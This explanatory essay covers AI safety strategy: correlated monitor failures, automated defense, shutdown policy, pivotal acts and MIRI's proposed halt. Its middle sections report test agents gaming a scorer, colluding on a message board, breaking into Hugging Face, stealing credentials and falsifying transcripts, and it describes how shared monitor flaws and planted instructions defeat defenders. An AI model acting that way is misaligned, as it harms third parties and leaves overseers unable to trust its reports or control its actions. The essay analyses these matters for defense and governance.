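*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) examines how people would fare even if every superintelligence were misaligned. It models an AI that cares nothing for people and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, and the AI can buy it or steal it. The AI likes unpunished theft best and punished theft least, so it will trade if it expects punishment. People will punish theft only if doing so leaves them better off than tolerating it.

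Thompson then weakens humanity's position in three stages. In the first, the AI is too strong to punish, but it has rivals. People can flee from a greedy AI to a less greedy one, so each has a reason to limit what it takes. In the second, a single AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. It still lives off what people produce, so if it is patient it will take only part of their output, as a sensible dictator would. In the third, the AI has no long-term interest in people and would rob them and move on. People can threaten to produce only what they need to survive, and the AI then has to pay in advance for anything extra.

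Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor escape it, and the AI cares little about the future. Suppose everything people own is worth four years of their output, and the AI can either seize it all once or take 30 percent of output every year. If the AI values each year 5 percent less than the one before, the annual takings are worth six years of output to it, so it does better by letting people live and work. If it values each year 20 percent less, the annual takings are worth only a year and a half of output, so it does better by seizing everything at once.

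The argument is weak because it depends on human labor remaining valuable. Suppose the AI's own machines could use the same land and energy to produce twice as much as people do. To the patient AI, replacing people would be worth 40 years of human output, far more than the six years' worth it could get by taxing them. Its patience would no longer protect anyone, and would even make it more willing to accept the losses of a war.

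Rivalry between AIs has a similar limit, because people can flee to another AI only if it will accept them. The rivals could also agree on how much to take from people, as companies in a cartel agree on prices. Even when the argument succeeds, people survive as subjects of an AI they cannot remove.

Thompson also mentions a 2018 argument by Gans that a paperclip-making AI that wanted to seize the world's resources might hold back because it had an alignment problem of its own. It might have to delegate the work to other AIs without being sure it could control them. A superintelligence that had solved this problem would not have this reason to hold back.

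### Flaws that the defenders share

Even loyal defenders can fail together. Suppose five AI monitors check every action, each misses 10 percent of attacks, and a single alarm is enough to stop one. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss an attack is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each monitor's misses have a common cause, such as a gap in the training data that all five share. The attacks missed for this reason get past every monitor, which raises the chance that an attack succeeds about a thousandfold, to about 1 percent.

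| Number of monitors | Attacks missed if all misses are independent | Attacks missed if a tenth of misses have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0006% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.000000004% |

After the third monitor, adding more of the same kind has almost no effect. If a hundredth of misses were common to all the monitors, instead of a tenth, successful attacks would fall to about 1 in 1,000.

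The real risk could be higher, because these figures are based on random attacks. An attacker who knew about the shared flaw would use it every time and always succeed. If the monitors came from an open-weight model, the attacker could download a copy and search for the flaw in private.

Letting any one alarm stop an action also stops more harmless actions. If each monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless actions, five independent monitors will together stop nearly 5 percent of them. Requiring three of the five to agree would almost eliminate false alarms, but it would let through nearly 1 percent of attacks, even if the monitors' misses were independent. It would also let four similar monitors outvote the one that had detected a problem.

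In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, US Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model a financial system in which many AI agents run on one foundation model, a general-purpose AI that developers adapt to different tasks. Because all the agents depend on the same model, adding more of them cannot reduce the expected loss in the worst cases below a certain floor. There is a similar limit on what the monitors can detect, which redundancy cannot remove. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that institutions have to limit their dependence on any single foundation model before problems occur. Their analysis shows that a floor on losses exists, but their numbers are only illustrative and do not establish how high it would be.

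They also prove that detection cannot replace prevention against irreversible harm, but they assume that reviewers cannot intercept an irreversible action. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a guard like Scientist AI, which would check actions before they happen.

When Nagaraj and Lee add a deliberate attacker to their analysis, the shared model becomes an attractive target. If a single flaw opens every system, each additional user makes the attack more rewarding but no harder. Each organization also spends too little on prevention, because much of the harm from a breach falls on others. This underspending is a problem for LeCun's approach if it leaves defense to whichever AIs people buy. Bengio's laboratories could agree on how much to spend, but because they would share methods, they might also make the same mistakes.

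Designers can make monitors more diverse by using different companies' models, different training data, and checks that involve no AI, such as mathematical proofs or locks that people open by hand. The most independent monitor available may be an older or weaker AI, but it can still help. Suppose the designers replace one of the five similar monitors with a different one that misses 30 percent of attacks, for reasons unrelated to the others' misses. The share of random attacks that succeed falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 330. An attacker who knew the flaw in the other four would have beaten the original group every time, but would now succeed only 30 percent of the time.

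## Defense at machine speed and the removal of human decisions

An alarm about an attack helps only if someone or something acts on it. People may be too slow to stop a fast attack, so defenders have a strong reason to let software act before a person does.

There are three levels of human involvement, which differ in when a person can intervene:

- **Human in the loop:** the AI recommends an action, such as disconnecting a server, and does nothing until a person approves.
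- **Human on the loop:** the AI acts at once, but a person watches and can stop or reverse the action.
- **Fully automatic response:** the AI acts, and nobody can intervene before the action has had its effect.

The level of automation depends on speed as well as on the rules. A company may give a supervisor a veto, but if the supervisor needs five minutes to understand an alarm and the AI finishes its response in two seconds, the response is fully automatic in practice.

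People can use knowledge that isn't built into a warning system. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five. Automatic responses also leave people less time to back down. In *Tipping the Scales* (2025), Caleb Withers warns that fully automated cyberattacks would undermine people's ability to de-escalate. If the defense were automatic too, several attacks and counterattacks could occur before any official heard of the first.

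### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how long each stage of a response can take. According to OpenAI's technical report, it was the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack on a set of tasks called ExploitGym, many of which seem to have been impossible. The agents looked for ways to cheat, and some inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions.

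METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the agents' behavior. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' conduct around the attack, so the investigators did not assess the company's safeguards or response.

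*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026), 7,677 of them took place on Saturday, July 11, an average of one every 11 seconds.

| Stage | Who or what acted | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From an early alert at OpenAI to the breach of Hugging Face | Software raised the alert on June 27, and on-call staff let the test continue | 2 weeks |
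| From the first command on a Hugging Face server to high-level control of several groups of servers | The agents | Under 13 hours |
| From the first command to the last recorded action | Hugging Face's security team, which cut network access | 46 hours |
| Reconstructing the attack | AI systems run by Hugging Face's staff | Hours instead of the usual days |
| From the last recorded action to evidence that OpenAI's agents might be responsible | Staff at both companies | About 7 days |
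| From a new alert at OpenAI on July 19 to the first shutdowns | OpenAI's staff | 5 hours 34 minutes |

An AI system that sorted Hugging Face's security records connected the signals that revealed the break-in, but Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the alert did not reach the on-call team. People then ended the attack by closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

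Hugging Face's responders first asked commercial AI models to analyze the attack, but the models' safeguards, which could not distinguish investigators from attackers, blocked the requests. The company switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that when a leading model is attacking, defenders need access to nearly the best AI "within hours or even minutes."

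Software at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity two weeks before the breach. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and learned that the agents were using an improvised message board, but advised that there was no need to stop. The humans in the loop made the wrong decision, although the mistake is easier to see in hindsight.

The delay on July 19 also gave agents in another test time to do harm. Within three hours of the new alert, they had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An hour later they had full control of one of OpenAI's servers. Three minutes before responders began stopping the tests, the agents solved the task OpenAI had actually set them.

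### OpenAI's plan for automatic shutdown

OpenAI now uses AI monitors that read its agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, whereas in June the test kept running.

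OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if nobody responded quickly to an alert. Other tools would let responders halt every test of a given type at once. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI's goal is to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues." People would still decide when to restore anything that was shut down.

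OpenAI estimates that its new monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have helped only if the team had then stopped the test, so the new default matters as much as the earlier warning. An hour for notification and review would also be a large improvement on the response of July 19, but in that hour an attacking AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person could do the equivalent of two days' thinking.

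A shutdown also depends on detection. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitors caught 8 of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them, so automatic shutdown would not have stopped those 20. A developer might also be unable to shut down an AI it has detected. OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since their models were running on its own computers, but it could not switch off a copy running on someone else's.

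In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He gives no calculation for the date, and hijacking most of the internet is a far larger task than breaking into one company. But in such an attack, a few hours could matter a great deal. Responders can shut down a test in one company's data center, but no single owner could turn off a botnet spread over millions of machines in many countries.

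### When to act without asking

Acting at once prevents damage if the alarm is real and causes damage if it is false. A defender should let the machine act automatically when

p × (extra damage from waiting) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

where *p* is the chance that the alarm is real. If *p* is 0.1 and a false alarm costs $1 million, the right side is $900,000, so waiting must cost more than $9 million to justify an automatic response.

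| Chance that the alarm is real | Damage from waiting that justifies acting automatically, if a false alarm costs $1 million |
|---|---|
| 1% | Over $99 million |
| 10% | Over $9 million |
| 50% | Over $1 million |
| 90% | Over $111,000 |

The damage from waiting for a human decision depends on how fast the attack is and how long people take to respond. Suppose an alarm has a 10 percent chance of being real, and a real attack does $2 million of damage an hour. If people need five and a half hours, as OpenAI's staff did on July 19, a real attack does $11 million of damage before they respond, and the machine should act without them. If they can decide in half an hour, the damage is only $1 million, and people should make the decision. But if the attack becomes ten times as fast, it does $10 million of damage even in half an hour, and the machine should act without them again. People lose the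 decision in that case only because the attack is faster, since the machine's judgment has not improved.

The rule assumes that the automatic response works. If the response stops only half of real attacks, waiting must cost twice as much, or $18 million in the first example, to justify using it. The rule also assumes that people would make the right decision if they had time. The case for waiting is weaker the more often they would get it wrong, as they did in June.

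Automatic action is easier to justify when fewer alarms are false. Suppose one in 10,000 sessions on a network is hostile, and a monitor catches 90 percent of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Fewer than 1 percent of its alarms are real. If acting on a false alarm costs $1 million, automatic action is justified only when waiting for a human during a real attack would cost more than $111 million. SANS, a security training organization, recommends decoys such as fake credentials, because AI agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. If half of all attackers touch a decoy, and only one harmless user in 100,000 does so by mistake, 83 percent of the decoy's alarms are real. The threshold falls to $200,000, even though the decoy misses far more attacks than the monitor.

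The rule gives poor guidance when the possible loss is catastrophic. If someone values the loss from a takeover at a quadrillion dollars and a false alarm at $1 million, the rule favors an automatic response to any alarm with more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being real. A defender that followed it would shut things down constantly. The mistake is to assume that every false alarm would do only $1 million in damage. A shutdown that cut off electricity across a continent could kill many people, and a mistaken counterattack could start a war. For such actions, either responding to a false alarm or ignoring a real one could be catastrophic, and nobody knows *p* well enough to trust the formula's answer.

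### Hutchins's objection

In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who halted the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, rejects the claim that only AI can stop fast attacks. He points out that attackers have automated their work for decades. In 1988 the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 the number of computers infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes.

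Language models are slow compared with a worm like WannaCry, which Hutchins writes could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello." He argues that prevention works better than an AI that reacts to attacks, and that stopping even the fastest attacks does not require AI. He also says that most criminals have not adopted generative AI, because they can buy better tools ready-made. However, Fortune (2026) reports that the security company Sysdig documented a ransomware attack in July that an AI agent carried out entirely on its own.

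Much of the evidence from Hugging Face supports Hutchins. Even on the busiest day, the agents' average action took longer than Slammer took to double. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, blames poor isolation of the test environment, a problem that security engineers have faced for over 30 years. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends old remedies, such as giving each account only the access it needs. According to noze, one shared account with far too much authority gave the agents control of several groups of servers. An engineer could have corrected that setting years earlier without using AI or needing to act quickly.

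The objection is only partly right against a superintelligence. A worm repeats the same attack, so a single patch can protect everyone who installs it. Before Slammer and WannaCry appeared, Microsoft had already published patches for the flaws they exploited. But an AI agent that fails can try something else. Hugging Face's engineers, quoted in Willison (2026), say that AI agents let an attacker test far more routes and replace failed ones much faster. OpenAI repaired its test environment on July 5 and 6 and resumed the tests on July 7, but agents had reached the internet again by 12:06 a.m. on July 8.

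Some kinds of prevention don't depend on how inventive the attacker is. An AI cannot steal a password that no longer exists, or use a network to reach a machine that isn't connected to it. But most prevention means finding weaknesses before the attacker does, and against a superintelligence, defenders would need very capable AI for that too.

However, they could use that AI in advance and have people review the repairs before installing them. Hutchins's argument is therefore a better reason to keep people involved than to do without AI. It is weaker in practice because organizations often fail to do the work. Tech Trenches cites Verizon figures showing that organizations had fully repaired only 26 percent of the flaws on a US government list of flaws attackers are known to use, and that the median repair took 43 days.

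### How automatic defense goes wrong

An automatic defender can shut down healthy systems and so cause the damage an attacker wanted. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) tested for this with four leading models from around the start of 2026. Each model responded to 40 simulated break-ins. It had 15 steps in which to search records and read emails, and it could isolate computers, block internet domains or reset accounts.

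| Model | Break-ins in which it took defensive action | Break-ins with at least one wrong action | Average step of first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often acted against innocent targets too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made mistakes in the fewest cases, mainly because it acted in the fewest. When it acted, it made at least one mistake 72 percent of the time, about the same as DeepSeek 3.2's 70 percent. Newer models may show more restraint, and the simulation covered only one common type of break-in.

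Attackers can exploit this tendency. Barnes planted instructions in the emails and records that the models had to read, and instructions that fit their context influenced the models' actions in 15 to 25 percent of cases. An attacker might be able to take a hospital's network offline just by forging evidence of an infection, which would lead the hospital's own defensive system to disconnect it.

Automatic systems can also trigger one another. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes, partly because trading programs reacted to one another's sales, and then recovered most of the loss in about half an hour. Defenders could cause a similar cascade. If one company's AI cuts a connection, a second company's AI may interpret the sudden silence as an attack and cut its own connections.

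If each shutdown causes an average of *R* others, then for *R* below 1 a single false alarm leads to

total shutdowns = 1 / (1 − R)

The total is two shutdowns when *R* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If *R* reaches 1, the formula has no finite answer, and the cascade continues until no systems are left to shut down or somebody interrupts it. Each company may have tested its own defender thoroughly and still not know *R*, because *R* depends on everyone else's defenders.

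Worse, the attacker could take over the defender. To shut systems down quickly, an automatic defender needs authority over all of them, so its credentials are among the most valuable things an attacker can steal. OpenAI does not report that its agents used the monitoring credentials they took on July 19, but a more ambitious attacker could use such access to blind the defender or order its own shutdowns. The defender might also be misaligned. Once it can act without approval, people can no longer stop a harmful action by refusing a request, and the defender's alignment is the main protection left. People would rely on that alignment most in emergencies they had never been able to test.

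Automatic counterattacks are especially dangerous because the defender may not know who the attacker is. The agents attacked Hugging Face from a system belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, so a defender that destroyed the source would have hit a bystander. Nobody found evidence that OpenAI's models were responsible until about a week after the attack ended, and by then, according to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already called in the FBI. Schneier thinks the incident would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. An automatic defender that guessed wrong about a foreign attacker could cause such a crisis before a person had checked the guess.

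### Letting machines act within limits

Defenders can keep control without approving every step. They can let an AI act alone if people approved the action beforehand and can undo it, and if the action ends after a fixed time.

People can approve a defender AI's actions in advance, when they have time to think. Engineers can decide in March which servers the AI may disconnect in July, and ask a hospital that relies on them which ones it cannot spare. The approval can also limit the size of the response. Axios describes a commercial product, MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, that lets an operator stop a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. A defender AI might be allowed to take the smaller steps alone but have to ask a human before taking the largest.

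False alarms cost less when automatic actions are reversible and have time limits. Suppose disconnecting a group of servers costs $40,000 an hour. If the AI can disconnect them until further notice and people take 25 hours to discover the mistake, a false alarm costs $1 million. If the disconnection ends after half an hour unless a person renews it, a false alarm costs $20,000. With a 10 percent chance that the alarm is real, the minimum damage that justifies automatic action falls from $9 million to $180,000. The half hour also gives people time to look at the evidence.

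Financial markets already use such pauses. During the flash crash, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterward. The software only had to interrupt the programs that were reacting to one another, which required no analysis of the crash. Such a pause also lowers *R* if other companies' defenders know that a silent system may just be waiting.

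A policy that combined these limits might look like this:

| Action | Harm if the alarm is false | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent and save its state | A little lost work | The AI, with human review afterward |
| Disconnect a group of servers for 30 minutes | A short outage | The AI, if two independent monitors agree; a person must renew it |
| Delete data or destroy a model | Permanent loss | A person, in advance |
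| Attack the computers that an intrusion comes from | Harm to bystanders, possible retaliation | A person with legal authority, in advance |

An attacker could also exploit the time limit by staying quiet until the disconnection expired, or by setting off so many false alarms that tired staff stopped renewing disconnections. For the most dangerous systems, it is safer to keep them off until a person approves restarting them, as OpenAI plans to do. Without a time limit, false alarms cause more disruption, so this approach suits an experimental AI model better than a power grid. Some actions are also less reversible than they look. Reconnecting a hospital's computers after half an hour does not undo any harm to patients in the meantime.

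The person who approves a restart also needs to know what happened, and when events move at machine speed, most of that information comes from other machines. Hugging Face's staff could not practically have reconstructed 17,600 actions by hand. According to SANS, the records also contained agents' musings and test code that resembled malicious software. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI's agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and that more than 7 percent of the transcripts contained such falsified results. The examples the investigators saw were simple tests and easy to notice. A superintelligence would presumably falsify its records more convincingly. To decide independently, people would need records that the agents could not alter, and help reading them from an AI unrelated to both the attacker and the defender.

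## Pivotal acts: using an aligned AI to prevent rival systems

An aligned AI would not have to defeat a misaligned superintelligence at machine speed if it could keep anyone from building one. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call an action that does this a "pivotal act."

### What counts as pivotal

A pivotal act is usually defined as one that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later," a definition from *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. In practice, that means an act that saves humanity from destructive AI or greatly improves its chances. Until late 2021, researchers also used "pivotal" for events that would destroy the world, which they now call existential catastrophes.

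Arbital restricts the term "pivotal act" because people are tempted to stretch it. For example, a researcher seeking an AI safety grant could propose to study unemployment among truck drivers, reasoning that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. Each link may be real, but truck drivers' jobs are only one of countless influences on relations between countries, and a pivotal act has to make a large difference more directly than that.

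The entry compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligences, and red ones are good while black ones are deadly. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal. A card that slowed the dealing by 1 percent would not be pivotal. Neither would one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent, though that improvement would be welcome.

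| Event | Pivotal? | Effect on the danger |
|---|---|---|
| A limited AI stops all hostile superintelligences from arising | Yes | Removes it, at least for a time |
| An AI copies 50 researchers' minds into computers and runs them at 10,000 times human speed | Yes | Gives each of them about 27 years a day to work on alignment |
| A world government closely monitors dangerous technologies | Borderline | Holds it back while the monitoring works |
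| A sealed AI proves theorems that people chose in advance | No | None, unless somebody finds a theorem whose proof would make the world safe |
| Somebody cures cancer | No | None, because others can still build dangerous AI |

*“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022) criticizes using the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A reply under the post points out that a delay does qualify if somebody has a plan for using it. If the plan needs six years, a six-year delay is enough. Without such a plan, the delay has to last until researchers solve alignment.

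Another commenter dislikes the concept of a pivotal act because it encourages people to look for a single heroic intervention. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of protection. Arbital's card game has the same weakness, because a card that adds one percentage point does not count as pivotal, even though forty of them would raise the chance of a red ace from 50 to 90 percent.

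### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky made the case for a pivotal act in discussions in 2021 and in an essay in 2022. He supposes that a careful team builds the first AGI and manages to keep it from doing harm. His argument then runs as follows:

1. Rivals will have the same ability within three months to two years, through their own research or by stealing the code. Even if the first three owners are careful not to give their AGI too much computing power, a fourth will not be.
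2. Persuasion will not stop all of them. Many developers expect AGI to be exciting or profitable and do not believe it could destroy the world. An agreement among the largest powers would only buy time, because better algorithms and cheaper chips keep bringing AGI within reach of weaker groups.
3. Safer products will not stop them either. A sponge is perfectly safe, but building one does not prevent a competitor from destroying the world six months later.
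4. The careful team therefore has to use its AI to stop everyone else, by something about as forceful as destroying all the world's advanced chips.
5. No AI that is safe merely because it is weak could do that.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs," in which microscopic machines spread across the Earth to find and melt the chips that train and run most AI systems. He uses it as a slight overestimate of the power an AI would need. He said he could see an act that would be easier than controlling such machines in the open, but he did not describe it. He does not recommend burning all GPUs, and he expects the public to find every real pivotal act unacceptable too.

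Burning the chips once would not be enough, because factories could start replacing them within months. If the machines destroyed the factories too, engineers could rebuild them, train AI on ordinary processors, or design chips that the machines did not recognize. Yudkowsky therefore specified that the machines would also prevent anyone anywhere in the world from building a system with more than one networked GPU, for as long as necessary.

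He thought no weak AI could do this because people had looked for a suitable act and found none, and because people could already perform the act themselves if it did not require a dangerous level of intelligence.

An AI can be far better than people at one task before it is dangerous in general. The AI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did what no mathematician had managed, but they could not have overpowered humanity. Stopping rival systems is a poor candidate for such a task, because the rivals would resist, and overcoming resistance takes the same abilities that make an AI dangerous. Designing a chip that blocks forbidden training is more promising, but governments would still have to make everyone use it, and an AI that only designs chips can't do that for them.

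### An AI limited to one task

Even if the act requires a powerful AI, its builders might not have to teach it everything that people value. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that carries out a series of human orders, each of which it can finish with limited effort. The alternative is a "Sovereign," which pursues long-term goals on its own judgment.

The task-limited AI may be easier to align because it can ask its users what they mean before and during a task. Its builders can also leave out abilities that the task does not require, such as a detailed understanding of human minds. They also have less to explain to it. Telling an AI how to cure cancer without harming patients is hard, but probably easier than describing all of human morality.

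In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal act with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Even so, Arbital calls the problem "insanely difficult" for a task-limited AI, compared with "impossibly difficult" for a Sovereign. Arbital also warns that users would be continually tempted to misuse a task-limited AI, because it does whatever they order.

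In the discussion under the entry, Christiano objected that such an AI would be at a great disadvantage if people had to make all its longer-term decisions. People would need other AIs to help them decide, and those AIs would need human decisions too, so the work would multiply. He preferred an AI that predicts what its users would tell it to do. Yudkowsky answered that predicting people's wishes correctly could be much harder than doing a modest job with few side effects. He argued that an AI could make a burrito without knowing what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society.

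Destroying the world's advanced chips would be an attack on every major power, and openly planning it could turn governments against the team before its AI was ready. A commenter asked Yudkowsky why the nearest authorities wouldn't arrest the team and seize the AI. He admitted that he didn't know how to solve this, though he thought it looked much less impossible than alignment. The best he could suggest was that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, might make an emergency pact with Singapore's government. The commenter doubted that a country that small could resist pressure from larger ones.

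Without a strong government behind the team, its AI would have to hold off all governments for as long as the ban lasted. It would have to foresee military attacks, find hidden projects, decide which hospitals' computers to spare, and judge how much force was acceptable. The job would have no natural end, and doing it well would require good judgment about most of what people care about. An AI that could do it safely would be nearly as hard to align as a Sovereign.

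Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, adds that a company powerful enough to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate any other policy it liked. He argues that governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence, and he thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly and effectively they would respond. He expects aligned AIs to reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as by speeding up alignment research and convincingly demonstrating the risks. This work takes time, and there may not be much left. According to a comment on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, Christiano now puts the chance of a slow takeoff, by his own definition, at only 40 percent.

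Yudkowsky himself came to doubt that developers could securely limit an AGI. According to *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, he and several others think nobody can reliably cripple an AGI in one area without ruining it altogether. He compares the problem to driving, where any method that works for red cars also works for blue ones.

A commenter on *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* attributes the interest in pivotal acts to a belief that AI will be able to perform one long before anybody can trust it to improve itself and expand industry. If fully trustworthy AI came early, a large civilization equipped with it would discover new dangers before any small group did, and could safely enforce a ban on them. A pivotal act is therefore most useful if a limited AI is much easier to align than a Sovereign. But the limited AI would have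 to hold off every government, which removes much of that difference in difficulty.

### Whether intelligence is what the team would lack

Another objection is that even a brilliant AI could not carry out a pivotal act in time. A commenter who had worked on hardware and software projects argued in 2022 that thinking of a solution had probably taken less than 1 percent of the effort. If that is typical, an AI that did all the thinking instantly would shorten a ten-year project by at most about five weeks.

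Microscopic chip-melting machines would need tiny processors and power supplies, and factories to make them. By the commenter's figures, electronic parts normally took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive, and some took a year or more during the chip shortage. If the team had to order parts for five successive versions, the waiting alone would take 14 to 17 months in normal times and five years in a shortage. The rivals in Yudkowsky's scenario would be ready in three months to two years.

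Software sabotage would be faster, but it has never been as thorough as a pivotal act would have to be. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly developed, attacked one known type of equipment in Iran's nuclear program and, by the commenter's estimate, destroyed only about 10 percent of the centrifuges. A worm aimed at every AI project worldwide would have to break many kinds of equipment, and it could not reach spare chips in a storeroom.

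Nobody knows how many of these trials a superintelligence could skip, but the objection also applies to a misaligned AI. If that AI also needed years to build the machines for a takeover, governments would have longer to find it, and the careful team would have less reason to act drastically. The defender is worse off only if the misaligned AI has a shortcut, such as releasing a pathogen, because there is no equally easy way to prevent everyone from building AI.

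The same doubt applies to acts that consist mainly of research. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up as AI becomes more capable, arguing that structural barriers hold it back. If the paper is right, the 50 researchers running at 10,000 times human speed would achieve less in a day than 27 years of work each would suggest.

### MIRI's turn to an international halt

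In 2021 Yudkowsky did not expect governments to solve the problem. He said that even a handful of major governments could not stop others from building AGI unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. MIRI has since tried to persuade governments to take the threat almost that seriously. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favors building an "Off Switch," meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, followed by an internationally coordinated halt. Yudkowsky and Soares's book came with *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

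A halt appeals to people who are pessimistic about alignment because governments could enforce it with inspectors, satellites and spies, without an aligned AI. A pivotal act requires an AI aligned well enough for one enormous task, and Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to solve alignment before the first superintelligence is built.

The United States and China would lead the agreement, each with a veto, and other countries would join later. The agreement would limit the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a model.

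| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No restriction |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the training on site |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ of further training for a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that by 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not build better general-purpose ones.

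Within 120 days, countries would have to move every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into facilities that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a cheat who stayed below the limit would make slow progress. The rule resembles Yudkowsky's ban on systems with more than one networked GPU, but inspectors, rather than microscopic machines, would enforce it.

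The agreement also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues dislike this but consider it unavoidable, because the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, too few for the agreement to require even monitoring.

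Members would normally respond to a violation first with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, or in an emergency, they could sabotage or bomb the facilities involved, even in countries that had never signed, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips. Abecassis describes the members as a defensive military coalition. The halt shares the purpose of a pivotal act and some of its violence, but governments would carry it out under published rules.

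### Why MIRI does not rely on defense

Scher and colleagues reject the more familiar approach of building defenses and adapting to new dangers, for three reasons. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may be cheap to use and infeasible to defend against. Others, such as hacking, may favor attackers until defenders have secured every critical system. And a superintelligence might invent weapons or methods of manipulation that nobody has thought of. They think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one catastrophic technology will be too difficult to defend against.

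The point about timing is the best supported, because attackers can already exploit flaws before repairs reach users. The prediction about unknown weapons is plausible but impossible to test. All three reasons also count against a defender AI that waits for an attack, since it too would have to defend every domain, so they favor prevention, whether by an AI or by governments.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the will to adopt their plan. They say it would mean giving up useful AI, cost industry money, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also acknowledge that, because the chips would still exist, a country that broke the agreement might build a superintelligence before others could stop it. North Korea similarly left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear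 weapons despite sanctions.

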